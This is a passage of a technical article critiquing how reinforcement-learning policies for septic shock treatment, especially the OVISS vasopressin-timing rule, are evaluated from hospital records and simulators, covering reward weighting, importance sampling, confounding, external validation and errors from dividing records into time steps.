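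The point for reducing norepinephrine is more troubling because vasopressin partly substitutes for it. Adding vasopressin lets doctors give less norepinephrine, which earns the point whether or not the patient is any better off. The SOFA score also depends partly on the norepinephrine dose, so the same substitution can earn points twice. Training on this reward can therefore lead a program to recommend vasopressin widely even if the drug doesn't save lives.

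When Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal weights on every part of the reward, the results were no longer statistically significant. The finding therefore depends on the chosen weights, but equal weights also make death less important. Murray and colleagues suggest the opposite test, in which the smaller rewards could never outweigh a death.

### The rule's value and the deaths of patients who matched it

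The first of the study's two main results is an estimate of the rule's value from weighted importance sampling (WIS), which relies on the assumptions about support and confounding described earlier. In the validation data, the rule scored 31 points higher than the clinicians (95% interval 15 to 52). Among the 628 held-out California patients, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129).

The 31 points are hard to interpret in terms of patient outcomes. About 41% of the external patients died in hospital, so at 20 points per death, preventing all of those deaths would add only about 8 points before discounting. But the reported advantage on the mortality part of the reward alone was 29 points, so that part must include hours survived or use some other scale. The largest advantage, 35 points, was for norepinephrine dose.

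The article gives no effective sample size, but its counts indicate how few patients received the treatment the rule recommended. Clinicians gave vasopressin at some point to 2,362 patients for whom the rule also recommended it, but only 338 of them started it in the hour the rule recommended. If these figures cover the same 10,217 external patients as the others, another 509 patients never received the drug and the rule never recommended it for them. That would bring the number whose treatment matched the rule throughout to about 850, or 8%. In the largest group, about 6,500 patients, the rule recommended vasopressin but clinicians never gave it.

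The second result concerns deaths that actually happened. Kalimouttou and colleagues marked each hour of each record as concordant if the clinician had done what the rule recommended. They then related concordance to mortality with a pooled logistic regression, which, leaving out the adjustment variables, has the form

$$\log\frac{p_{i,t}}{1-p_{i,t}}=\alpha_t+\beta\,C_{i,t}$$

where $p_{i,t}$ is the probability that patient $i$ dies at hour $t$, $\alpha_t$ is the baseline for that hour, and $C_{i,t}$ is 1 if the hour was concordant and 0 otherwise. To adjust for differences between patients, they weighted the data by the inverse of the estimated probability of treatment. The adjusted odds ratio, $e^\beta$, was 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

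This ratio compares concordant hours with discordant ones. A patient who received vasopressin five hours later than the rule advised contributes hours to both groups. Usual care also includes both kinds of hours, so the ratio is not a comparison with usual care, although CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* describes it as one. The ratio also does not estimate how many people would die if a hospital adopted the rule, since most patients would then receive a drug that they did not receive in the records.

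Concordance was also associated with much lower odds of needing kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). That interval is suspiciously narrow. About 1,470 external patients began the therapy after shock onset, and even if those events were split evenly between concordant and discordant hours, the interval should have run from about 0.42 to 0.52. The analysis may have counted some patients more than once. *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk* (2026) found no such benefit in patients with cirrhosis, not all of whom had sepsis.

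### How much confounding would explain the result

Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46 for the mortality result, which follows from the odds ratio of 0.81. When an outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, which here is 0.90. The inverse is 1.11, so the E-value is $1.11+\sqrt{1.11\times0.11}$, or about 1.46. The same calculation for the upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives 1.27. An unrecorded factor would therefore need only modest associations with both concordance and death to make the result non-significant.

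Several unmeasured factors could be confounders. The data did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control. Murray and colleagues add the choice of antibiotics and the results of bacterial cultures. Vaidya mentions heart ultrasound and the patient's response to fluids, both of which doctors may consider before starting vasopressin.

The study included two falsification tests, which look for associations that should not exist. In the first, concordance showed no clear association with whether death fell in an odd-numbered or even-numbered time block (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). A negative control outcome is useful only if it shares the causes of the real outcome. This one could hardly have detected confounding by severity, because sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd-numbered blocks than in even-numbered ones.

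The second test replaced the learned rule with one that started vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock onset. Following that rule was not associated with lower mortality either (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). But this is a real treatment strategy that might help or harm, so it isn't clear what result to expect. If most patients benefit from early vasopressin, as the learned rule implies, the lack of benefit here is somewhat surprising.

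Other changes to the analysis weakened the main finding. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). With two-hour intervals, the result was not significant. Adding hospital and unit characteristics to the Pennsylvania analysis gave 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01), which the article calls consistent with the original. The odds ratio is still below 1, but its interval now includes 1, the value for no association.

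### What a change of hospital can expose

A policy can depend on details of the place where it was trained. Clinicians started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.14 µg/kg/min at the California hospitals and 0.60 in Pennsylvania. A program trained in California might learn to interpret 0.14 as a sign of serious illness, although the same dose would mean something different in Pennsylvania. External records can reveal this dependence, as well as problems caused by differences in the mix of patients or in how treatment is recorded. OVISS's estimates favoured the rule in all three external sources, which is evidence against a purely local result.

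That evidence assumes the variables mean the same thing in every dataset. According to the article, only 1% of the MIMIC-IV patients were on a ventilator when shock began, compared with 57% in Pennsylvania. Zhang and colleagues found that about 91% of 2,415 septic shock patients from MIMIC-IV were on a ventilator. They defined shock differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 90 percentage points. Either the OVISS table contains an error or the study failed to identify most ventilated patients in that database. Ventilation is one of the rule's inputs, yet the favourable overall result did not reveal the problem.

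The selection of patients is also open to question. Murray and colleagues argue that researchers cannot reliably identify septic shock in MIMIC-IV and eICU-CRD using the standard criteria. Small differences in the definition of sepsis onset can produce quite different groups of patients.

The study by Zhang and colleagues also includes a less successful external test. The study is a *target trial emulation*, an analysis of records planned to resemble a particular randomised trial. It compared norepinephrine alone with norepinephrine plus either vasopressin or epinephrine within three hours of shock onset. In MIMIC-IV, adding epinephrine was associated with a 9.66-point reduction in the percentage of patients who died (interval 0.11 to 19.36). When Zhang and colleagues ran the analysis on eICU-CRD with the same settings, the estimate was an increase of 0.73 points.

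A researcher who had only the Boston data might have reported a benefit. But the second estimate doesn't refute the first, because only 71 patients in the eICU-CRD analysis received epinephrine and the interval ran from a reduction of 26 points to an increase of 28. External validation needs enough patients who received the treatment in question, and even a large dataset may include few of them.

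For vasopressin, the same study found no clear effect in either database. The MIMIC-IV estimate was 1.60 points higher mortality, with an interval from 7.79 lower to 5.47 higher. Two of the databases that supported the OVISS rule therefore provide no clear evidence for early vasopressin when analysed with a different method, although the intervals include a worthwhile benefit. Zhang and colleagues also cite another trial emulation that favoured starting vasopressin within six hours.

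### A bias that every hospital shares

External validation helps much less when the same bias occurs in every hospital. For example, unrecorded decisions to limit treatment can make withholding vasopressors look dangerous, as described earlier. Zhang and colleagues excluded patients who already had do-not-resuscitate orders or comfort care. Vaidya lists two exclusions for OVISS, missing laboratory results and repeat episodes of shock.

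Suppose the rule recommends vasopressin for 100 patients at each of two hospitals, and the drug has no effect. At the first hospital, 20 patients have limits on their care. None of them receives vasopressin, and 18 die. Half of the other 80 receive the drug, and 30% of each half die. In total, 12 of the 40 treated patients die (30%), compared with 30 of the 60 untreated patients (50%).

The second hospital has healthier patients and fewer decisions to limit care. Ten patients have limits on their care, and 9 of them die. The other 90 have a 20% risk of death, and again half of them receive vasopressin. Mortality is 20% with the drug and 33% without it. A drug with no benefit has therefore passed external validation, even though the hospitals differ in severity and practice.

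Kalimouttou and colleagues raise the possibility that early vasopressin is a sign of a vigilant team, whose close monitoring may be what improves survival. They also acknowledge that confounding could have obscured the true effect. Adjusting for hospital characteristics would not remove differences between teams or shifts within the same hospital.

Other research on early vasopressors also gives reason for caution. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (2026) reviewed nine non-randomised studies, six of which met the criteria for low risk of bias. Two of those six reached opposite conclusions, and the review bases its main conclusion on two randomised trials instead.

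### Randomised trials of vasopressin

Two large trials, VASST in 2008 and VANISH in 2016, had compared vasopressin with norepinephrine in septic shock. Neither showed a survival benefit, as noted in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a commentary from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine. VANISH, which gave vasopressin early, was designed to study kidney failure. It found no increase in days free of kidney failure, but its results did not rule out an important effect.

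These trials do not test the OVISS rule, because they assigned patients to one drug or the other, while the rule is meant for deciding each hour whether to add vasopressin for a patient already on norepinephrine. A drug with no average benefit in a trial could still help if doctors gave it to the right patients at the right time. In a secondary analysis of VASST, survival appeared better with vasopressin in less severe shock, but the evidence for a difference by severity was weak (p = 0.10) and no later trial has confirmed it.

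Murray and colleagues consider the OVISS benefit larger than expected. They cite pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which gave a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). The OVISS result converts to a risk ratio of about 0.90, which lies inside that interval, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The trials are also compatible with no benefit.

The ESICM commentary describes OVISS as "outstanding" and as a sign that algorithm-guided decisions may be superior. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician interviewed by CHEST Physician, said it does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do, but she took it as evidence that earlier vasopressin improves outcomes, in line with the guidelines. However, clinicians started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.37 µg/kg/min, which was already within the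 guideline range, and the rule's median of 0.20 was below it.

Vaidya supports a clinical evaluation in which a human checks the recommendations, but he would update the learning method first. OVISS used fitted Q-iteration, which can choose actions that clinicians never took in similar patients, and did not penalise such choices. He also wanted to know how accurately the study had modelled clinicians' choices and how many extreme weights it had capped. These points are harder for others to check because, according to the data-sharing statement, the study's data are not available.

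Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use would require randomised trials. Two registered trials address when to start vasopressin, but both use fixed norepinephrine thresholds instead of the learned rule. The larger, VASSPR, began in February 2024 and has a target of 2,050 participants. The University of Aberdeen describes it as a cluster-crossover trial, in which whole groups of patients are assigned to one strategy and later switch to the other. According to BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, one strategy recommends vasopressin once other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the other recommends it only at 0.4. Completion of the primary outcome was planned for July 2026.

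The other trial, CASPER-Pilot, is designed to randomise 300 patients at the Cleveland Clinic. According to Veeva's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, an alert prompts doctors to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is 10 to 20 micrograms per minute in one group and 20 to 35 in the other. The trial's main purpose is to test whether the alerts can get the two groups started on vasopressin at different times.

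VASSPR's thresholds lie on either side of the median doses at which the OVISS rule and the clinicians started vasopressin. If the lower threshold reduces deaths, the case for early vasopressin will be much stronger. Doctors could then start vasopressin at that threshold, and researchers would have to show that the learned rule does better.

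## Simulated patients for whom the true result is known

Trials like VASSPR take years, and another hospital's records contain only the outcomes of treatments doctors chose. Researchers can instead run a learned policy on simulated patients and count how many die.

In the usual experiment, a program simulates a doctor treating patients. The researchers save the records, delete some variables to mimic incomplete record-keeping, and learn a policy from the rest. They estimate the policy's value with off-policy evaluation (OPE), then use the policy to treat new simulated patients and compare the result with the estimate. Tang and Wiens ran a version of this experiment with no relevant variable missing, and fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) ranked the policies well. Estimates can be very inaccurate when the records omit important information.

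### A sepsis policy that could not see glucose

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) uses a small simulator of sepsis. Each patient has a heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose level, measured on scales such as low, normal and high. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. At each step, the doctor can turn antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation on or off. Patients die if at least three of the four measurements are abnormal, and are discharged once all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. The reward is +1 for discharge, −1 for death, and 0 if neither happens within 20 steps.

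The simulated doctor could see everything and followed the best policy for the simulator, but departed from it at random 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 patient courses and removed glucose and diabetes from the data. They then counted transitions between the remaining states, much as the AI Clinician study had, and calculated the best policy for the resulting table. In that table, they treated any action the doctor had never taken in a given state as fatal, so the learned policy never recommended such an action.

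The learned policy scored higher than the doctor's on both weighted importance sampling (WIS) and a model-based estimate, which used the transition table to generate new patient courses under the learned policy. But when the learned policy treated 1,000 new patients in the original simulator, it did worse than the doctor. Oberst and Sontag plot the gap but don't give figures for it. They deliberately gave the doctor a near-optimal policy and the program too little information, so we could learn little about hospitals from the gap's size. The experiment shows that two common estimates can agree on the wrong answer even when every recommended action appears in the records.

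The learned policy stopped treatment too early. Most patients had normal glucose, so those whose other three measurements were normal usually went home when treatment stopped. The table therefore gave stopping a high chance of success, even for a patient with dangerously low glucose. The doctor could see the glucose level and had a reason to continue, because vasopressors can raise glucose in this simulator's diabetic patients, according to the transition probabilities listed in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025).

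### Choosing which charts to read

Hospitals have no simulator that would reveal such a mistake, but they can review patients' charts, and Oberst and Sontag proposed a way to choose which charts to review. For each recorded patient, their method estimates what would have happened under the learned policy. These estimates, called *counterfactual* courses, match the recorded course until the policy's treatment first differs from the doctor's.

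They generated five counterfactual courses per patient and compared the most common outcome with the real one. In 10% of cases, the patient had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the policy. One such patient had very low glucose at several points where the policy would have stopped treatment, yet all five counterfactual courses ended in discharge. A doctor could see what was wrong with that prediction from the full chart, which would include the glucose results the model lacked. The method helps much less when the missing information is not in the chart either.

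Counterfactual courses also depend on an assumption that no data can test. Suppose a patient can move to one of four states, A to D. The probabilities are 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% under the treatment given, and 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% under the alternative. The patient moves to B. These probabilities do not determine where the same patient would have gone under the alternative, and nobody can observe the patient under both treatments to find out.

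Oberst and Sontag assume that the next state comes from a *Gumbel-Max* mechanism:

$$s'=\arg\max_j\,\bigl[\log p_j+g_j\bigr]$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of state $j$ and each $g_j$ is an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution. The method draws values of $g_j$ that are compatible with what happened, then keeps these values, which represent the patient's luck, while substituting the probabilities under the other treatment.

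This mechanism has *counterfactual stability*, which means that the outcome can change from $i$ to $j$ only if the new treatment multiplies the probability of $j$ by more than it multiplies the probability of $i$. In the example, the probability of B stays the same and that of C falls, so the patient could not have moved to C. The probability of D rises, so D is possible. The Gumbel-Max mechanism gives a 77% chance that the patient would still have moved to B and a 23% chance of D. A different mechanism with the same treatment probabilities would send every such patient to C.

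The choice of mechanism affects which charts doctors read, but it doesn't change the policy's average value under the model. The counterfactual courses were about as overoptimistic on average as the model-based estimate, because both came from the same transition table.

### How much hidden influence would overturn a result

Instead of looking for the missing variable, researchers can ask how strong its influence would have to be. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, describe that strength with a number, $\Gamma$ (gamma), which is at least 1. For any two treatments $a$ and $a'$, they assume

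$$\frac{\pi_b(a\mid h,u)\,/\,\pi_b(a'\mid h,u)}{\pi_b(a\mid h,u')\,/\,\pi_b(a'\mid h,u')}\le\Gamma$$

where $h$ is the recorded history, and $u$ and $u'$ are two possible values of something the doctor knew but did not record. If $\Gamma=1$, the unrecorded information had no effect on treatment. If $\Gamma=2$, it could at most double the odds of choosing one treatment over another.

In the earlier example of a useless drug, mortality was 16% among the 100 untreated patients and 34% among the 100 treated ones. To estimate mortality if nobody received the drug, a researcher needs to know what share of the treated patients would have died without it. If there is no confounding, the answer is 16%, or odds of 16 to 84. If $\Gamma=2$, the odds could be anywhere from half to twice that, which corresponds to a risk between 8.7% and 27.6%. Averaging this range with the 16% observed in the untreated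 patients changes the estimate of overall mortality from 16% to an interval of 12% to 22%.

| Γ | Mortality if nobody gets the drug | Mortality if everyone gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 34% |
| 2 | 12% to 22% | 27% to 42% |
| 2.7 | 11% to 25% | 25% to 46% |
| 16 | 9% to 46% | 19% to 62% |

The intervals meet at about 2.7, which is the *design sensitivity* of the conclusion that withholding the drug saves lives. In this example, doctors treated 80% of the sicker patients and 20% of the others, so the true $\Gamma$ is 16. A researcher who assumed that $\Gamma$ was no higher than 2 would still reach the wrong conclusion. Researchers cannot determine the right value from the data, so Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the doctors who make the decisions.

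For longer courses, they calculate the lower limit with a regression in which outcomes below the fitted value count $\Gamma$ times as much as those above it. But if hidden information affects every decision, the bias grows exponentially with the number of steps. In their illustration, treatment has no effect and half the patients have a good outcome. At each step, doctors are more likely to treat the patients who will do well anyway. With $\Gamma=2$ and 13 steps (the average length of stay in the Gottesman sepsis cohort), patients with good outcomes would outnumber the rest by about 90 to 1 among patients treated at every step. OPE would estimate a 99% success rate for always treating and 1% for never treating.

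Namkoong and colleagues therefore limit the confounding to a single decision whose position in the course of treatment is known. They tested the method on the Oberst and Sontag simulator, with up to five steps per patient. One policy always gave antibiotics at the first step and another never did, and both followed the optimal policy afterwards. In the simulated records, doctors were more likely to give antibiotics to patients who were going to improve anyway.

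With a true $\Gamma$ of 2, standard OPE overestimated the value of giving antibiotics first and underestimated the value of withholding them. It still ranked the policies correctly because early antibiotics did help. The intervals for $\Gamma=2$ did not overlap. In a second set of records, with a true $\Gamma$ of 5, the intervals did not meet until $\Gamma$ reached 5.6. A simpler bound, which rescales every return by $\Gamma$ in the unfavourable direction, supported the same conclusion only up to $\Gamma=1.75$.

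Another of their simulations concerned therapy for children with autism who speak very little. One policy began with a therapist and added a speech device for children who responded slowly. The other used the device throughout and was better, but standard OPE ranked it lower. With $\Gamma=2$, the lower limit for the therapist-first policy was low enough to show that confounding could explain its apparent advantage.

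The assumption that confounding affects only one decision is hard to justify for a whole stay in intensive care. Namkoong and colleagues argue that unrecorded illnesses mainly affect the first decision about antibiotics, after which doctors follow protocols. But families' decisions to stop vasopressors, which the sepsis records left out, often come near the end of the stay. The method also relies on importance weights, and they found estimation difficult beyond ten steps, while the AI Clinician's patient courses averaged 14 steps.

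### EpiCare and the accuracy of OPE without confounding

OPE can also fail when there are no hidden influences on treatment. In *EpiCare* (2024), Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick tested five OPE methods on eight invented diseases. Each disease has several hidden states that produce overlapping symptoms, and the best of 16 treatments depends on the state. The training data came from simulated trials that chose treatments at random, with probabilities weighted by how well each treatment worked on average. The patient's hidden state did not influence the choice, so there was no unmeasured confounding.

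For each disease, Hargrave and colleagues trained policies on 131,072 patient courses and applied OPE to another 131,072. They then ran each policy on 1,000 new simulated patients to find its true return. The errors below are root-mean-square errors across all eight diseases, while the returns are for one disease and are included for scale.

| Policy | True return, one disease | WIS error | Ordinary importance sampling error | Direct method error |
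|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded treatment | 24.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 76.5 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 46.9 |
| Deep Q-network | 77.0 | 10.9 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 79.4 | 10.7 | 37.7 | 106.4 |

The importance-sampling estimates were accurate only for the imitating policy and one other that stayed close to the recorded treatments. For the three best policies in the table, whose true returns differ by less than 3 points, the WIS errors range from 11 to 35. Errors that large and uneven could easily put the policies in the wrong order.

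The likely cause is again a lack of matching patients. The direct method avoids matching by predicting returns at each step with a regression, but it did even worse on the two policies with the highest returns. The direct method is simpler than FQE, which Hargrave and colleagues did not test.

They also found that the training data mattered. When a deep Q-network learned from simulated clinicians' decisions instead of the lottery, its return in one disease fell from 77.0 to −59.6. Hospital records are more like the clinicians' data, because doctors rarely try treatments they expect to be worse. However, with lottery data from fewer than 2,048 patients, no method beat the simulated standard of care, and the largest real trial of this kind had 2,876 patients.

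Hargrave and colleagues expect real care to be harder, and treat their results as an upper limit on how well these methods would perform. That is plausible, but eight random diseases with the same general settings cannot establish it, because different settings might make OPE more accurate.

### When virtual patients differ from one another

*DTR-Bench* (2024) uses simulators to compare learning algorithms on four tasks: chemotherapy, combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy, sepsis, and insulin for type 1 diabetes. It tests whether algorithms that perform well still do so under more realistic conditions. It does not test retrospective evaluation, because the algorithms learn by trial and error on the virtual patients.

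Luo starts with the original simulators and then varies how patients absorb and respond to drugs. Further versions add measurement noise and then missing values. The table shows the best average reward any algorithm achieved. Each task has its own reward scale.

| Task | Original | Varied drug response | Noise added | Missing values added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 371 | 170 | 134 | 132 |
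| Chemotherapy and radiotherapy | 161 | 136 | 140 | 125 |
| Sepsis | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| Diabetes | 171 | −145 | −152 | −151 |

In the original diabetes task, an algorithm called soft actor-critic scored 171, 47 points ahead of the next best. When the simulated patients varied, its score fell to −152 and a deep Q-network ranked first. No algorithm had a positive average score on the varied patients, and several did worse than simple rules such as giving no drug. A policy can therefore succeed in a simulator by learning how one virtual patient responds, without learning how to treat diabetes in general.

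The sepsis ranking also calls for caution because the algorithm that came first may simply have kept patients in hospital. With all three complications, the highest score was −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.27. If that deviation describes individual patients, whose rewards can only be −1, 0 or +1, about 6% of them died, 1% went home and 92% were still under treatment when the simulation ended.

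### Where the simulated physiology comes from

The "true" result in these experiments is true only of the simulator. Oberst and Sontag's simulator includes no infection or intravenous fluids, and its antibiotics work by lowering a high heart rate or high blood pressure. Luo says that the simulator's transition probabilities came from its author's experience. Such a simulator can show that OPE can fail, because one counterexample is enough. But a good result in it would be poor evidence that a sepsis policy is safe, since the policy might be harmful for reasons the simulator leaves out.

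*Mechanistic* simulators use equations for processes such as glucose absorption or tumour growth. They can predict the effect of a treatment that no doctor has tried, provided the equations still hold. But the numbers in those equations may come from quite different settings. The model of combined cancer treatment in DTR-Bench, for example, relies partly on data from mice. Luo notes that such simulators often leave out measurement noise and differences between patients. Their virtual doctors can be equally simple. EpiCare's standard of care follows a fixed rule for choosing treatments and does not reproduce the unrecorded judgements that make hospital data hard to use.

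*Learned* simulators use records to predict how patients change. They may resemble real patients more closely, but they extrapolate when a policy chooses something doctors rarely did, and they can repeat the biases in the records. Oberst and Sontag's transition table was a learned simulator, and it wrongly favoured the policy that had no access to glucose data. Testing a policy in a simulator fitted to the policy's own training records is still a form of OPE. Riachi and colleagues classify such models as direct methods, whose estimates are biased because a new policy leads patients into different states from those in the records.

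*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that combines the two approaches. It starts with equations for six physiological measurements in sepsis and uses a neural network to correct them to fit MIMIC-III patients. Wang and colleagues built 770 models of individual patients, then trained policies for single patients, clusters of similar patients and whole populations. They tested the policies on simulators of 70 patients whose data were not used in the cluster or population models.

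With decisions at fixed intervals, the average SOFA score for organ failure was 6.41 under the individual policies, 7.23 under the cluster policies and 7.96 under the population policies. The ranking could change with the measure or the learning method. When policies could also set the time of the next decision, cluster policies had a lower average SOFA score than population policies (7.16 against 7.45) but kept lactate at a safe level slightly less of the time (88.4% against 89.4%). When Wang and colleagues trained policies on stored data with conservative Q-learning, the cluster policy did worse than the population policy, though this comparison used only ten test patients.

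Individual policies did better partly because each was trained on the same simulator that was later used to test it. A new patient would have no such simulator. Wang and colleagues examined one patient in detail. The individual model, which was trained on that patient's full record, predicted the patient's course with a normalised squared error of 0.31. The error was 0.78 for the cluster model and 0.85 for the population model, neither of which was trained on that record. If the errors were normalised by the variance, as is usual, always predicting the patient's average would score 1, so these two models did only slightly better than that.

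Each individual model also learned from one patient's history, in which doctors followed a single course of treatment. Its predictions for other treatments depend on the equations and on how the network extrapolates. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a dataset of patients with acute hypotension to check that their findings did not depend on MIMIC-III, but that dataset consists of synthetic records generated from MIMIC-III.

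## Errors introduced by dividing patient records into time steps

In most of these simulators, the program gets a reading and makes a decision at every step. Hospital staff take readings and change doses at irregular times, so researchers usually divide each record into steps of equal length, four hours in most sepsis work, and combine everything within a step into one state and one action. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used data resampled to regular intervals, and only one explicitly modelled the irregular timing of decisions.

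Grouping events into time steps can misrepresent their order. A reading taken after a dose can be treated as part of the state that prompted the dose, or a reading that prompted the dose can look like its result.

### A vasopressor at 09:15

Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure averages 74 mm Hg between 04:00 and 08:00, above the usual target of 65. It then drops to 56 at 08:00 and is still 56 at 09:00. A doctor starts a vasopressor at 09:15. The readings at 10:00 and 11:00 are both 72, which is 16 mm Hg higher than before the drug.

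When records are divided into four-hour steps, a drug given between 08:00 and 12:00 belongs to that step. Researchers must then choose which readings to use as the patient's state before the drug was given.

| Readings used for the state | State | Next state | What the data seem to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same step as the drug (08:00 to 12:00) | 64 | Average from 12:00 to 16:00 | The doctor treated a pressure of 64 |
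| Preceding step (04:00 to 08:00) | 74 | 64 | The doctor treated a normal pressure, which then fell by 10 |
| Last reading before the drug | 56 | 72 | The doctor treated a pressure of 56, which then rose by 16 |

In the first row, half the readings in the state were taken after the drug was started. This is *look-ahead*, since the state contains information that nobody had when making the decision. In *Off by a beat*, Tang, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in sepsis research and called them *temporal misalignment*. In Frost and colleagues' summary, an action has already influenced any reading taken after it begins. The recommended remedy is to take the state from the preceding step, as in the second row.

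### How look-ahead survives a held-out test

Look-ahead can make a useful drug seem harmful even when there is no confounding. Suppose 200 patients have a blood pressure of 56 at the start of a step. Doctors choose 100 of them at random and give them a vasopressor immediately. In half of the treated patients, the pressure rises to 72 midway through the step, and 90% of them survive. In the other half, it stays at 56, and 50% survive. The untreated patients also stay at 56, and 60% survive. The drug therefore raises survival from 60% to 70%.

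If the state is the average pressure over the same step, the 50 patients who responded to the drug have a state of 64 and everyone else has a state of 56. In the lower state, 25 of the 50 treated patients survive (50%), compared with 60 of the 100 untreated (60%). The drug now looks harmful because the patients it helped are in the other state. A program trained on these data would withhold the drug at 56 and give it at 64, where every patient in the data received it.

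Weighted importance sampling (WIS) gives this policy a survival rate of

$$\frac{1.5\times60+1\times45}{1.5\times100+1\times50}=67.5\%$$

which is better than the clinicians' 65%. The effective sample size (ESS) is a healthy 145. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) also gives 67.5%, and the predicted survival rates of 50%, 60% and 90% are perfectly calibrated.

At the bedside, however, all 200 patients have a pressure of 56 when the decision is due, so the policy would withhold the drug from all of them. Their survival rate would be 60%, which is lower than under the clinicians and lower still than if everyone were treated.

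Held-out records prepared in the same way don't expose the mistake, because the preparation again moves the patients who responded to the drug into the state of 64. Records from another hospital would have the same fault if they were prepared this way. A test could catch the mistake only by giving the policy the readings available when each decision was made.

### What the preceding step leaves out

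Taking the state from the preceding step prevents look-ahead, so the policy needs only information that a doctor would have at the start of the step. But the doctor in the example acted on a pressure of 56, while the state contains a pressure of 74. The state therefore omits the reason for the treatment, even though the hospital recorded it.

Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, describe the bias from dividing records into time steps as a form of confounding. Unlike confounding from a doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient, it comes from how researchers prepare the data, so they can do something about it.

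Frost and colleagues measured how often the preceding-step method puts cause and effect in the wrong order. They searched the MIMIC-IV records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin infusions for cases where staff had apparently reacted to a glucose reading. They found 39,342 readings above 10 mmol/L that were followed by an increase in the insulin rate, after a median of 14 minutes, and 2,049 readings below 3.9 mmol/L that were followed by a reduction or stop, after a median of 8 minutes.

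When a reading and the response to it fall in the same step, the preceding-step method treats the reading as a result of the response. This happened to more than 70% of the pairs, and the proportion rose with the length of the step. If a response comes $d$ minutes after a reading and each step lasts $w$ minutes, the chance that both fall in the same step is about $1-d/w$. For a 14-minute delay, that is 77% with one-hour steps and 94% with four-hour steps.

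The count probably overstates the harm because it includes patients whose glucose had been high for hours. Their preceding step also contains high readings, so increasing insulin still makes sense. The reversal does the most harm when a patient's condition has just changed, and the count does not separate those cases.

Averaging within time steps also hid many episodes of high or low glucose in these records, since a reading of 3 and a reading of 9 average to a normal 6. Many steps also contained two or more changes to the insulin rate, and averaging them produced a dose that the patient might never have received.

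### Thirty virtual patients with diabetes

Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes to test whether such distortions make a policy worse. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator in place of animal studies for some insulin-delivery systems. They used 30 of its virtual patients (10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children), with 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for testing.

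A simulated course lasted up to 48 hours and ended early if glucose became dangerously low or high. The program's inputs were the time of day and the patient's glucose, insulin rate and recent carbohydrate intake. The simulator updated every 10 minutes, but the gap between decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to 2 hours. A program trained by trial and error stood in for the clinician. Frost and colleagues chose a version that performed at about 70% to 80% of its best, to leave room for improvement.

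They prepared four datasets from the resulting records. One kept the true gaps between decisions. In another, the interpolated dataset, every 10-minute update counted as a new decision, so an insulin rate held for an hour became six identical decisions. The other two averaged the records over two-hour and four-hour steps and took the state from the preceding step. On each dataset, they trained a program to imitate the recorded doses and also trained policies with two offline reinforcement learning methods, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning. They repeated each training run 50 times and tried the policies on the six test patients.

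Both reinforcement learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when trained on the original timings. They did worse with interpolated data, worse again with two-hour steps, and worst with four-hour steps. Every method trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician, and returns were up to 60% lower than with the original timings. The imitating program did especially badly. After it learned from two-hour or four-hour steps, nearly all its simulated courses ended early because of extreme glucose levels.

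FQE did not reveal these failures. Frost and colleagues scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the simulated clinician scores 1. For policies trained on two-hour or four-hour steps, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. Its estimates were reasonably accurate for the other two datasets. The interpolated data led to a worse policy, but FQE could detect that because the readings and doses were still in the right order.

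Frost and colleagues suggest a different cause for the poor results with interpolated data. The program learns to choose insulin rates that can be changed after 10 minutes, and such a rate may be harmful if it runs for two hours. However, the policy also did worse than expected when it could make a decision every 10 minutes. They attribute this to an accumulation of small errors, since a two-hour infusion becomes twelve separate decisions, each of which can push the patient into a condition that the training data did not cover.

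### How far the result applies to hospitals

The experiment took each state from the step before the action, which prevents look-ahead, so it shows that this alignment alone doesn't make long steps safe. It included no dataset in which state and action came from the same step, so it can't show which alignment is worse. Taking the state from the preceding step still seems the better default for a policy that people will use, because it at least keeps a treatment's effect out of the state paired with it.

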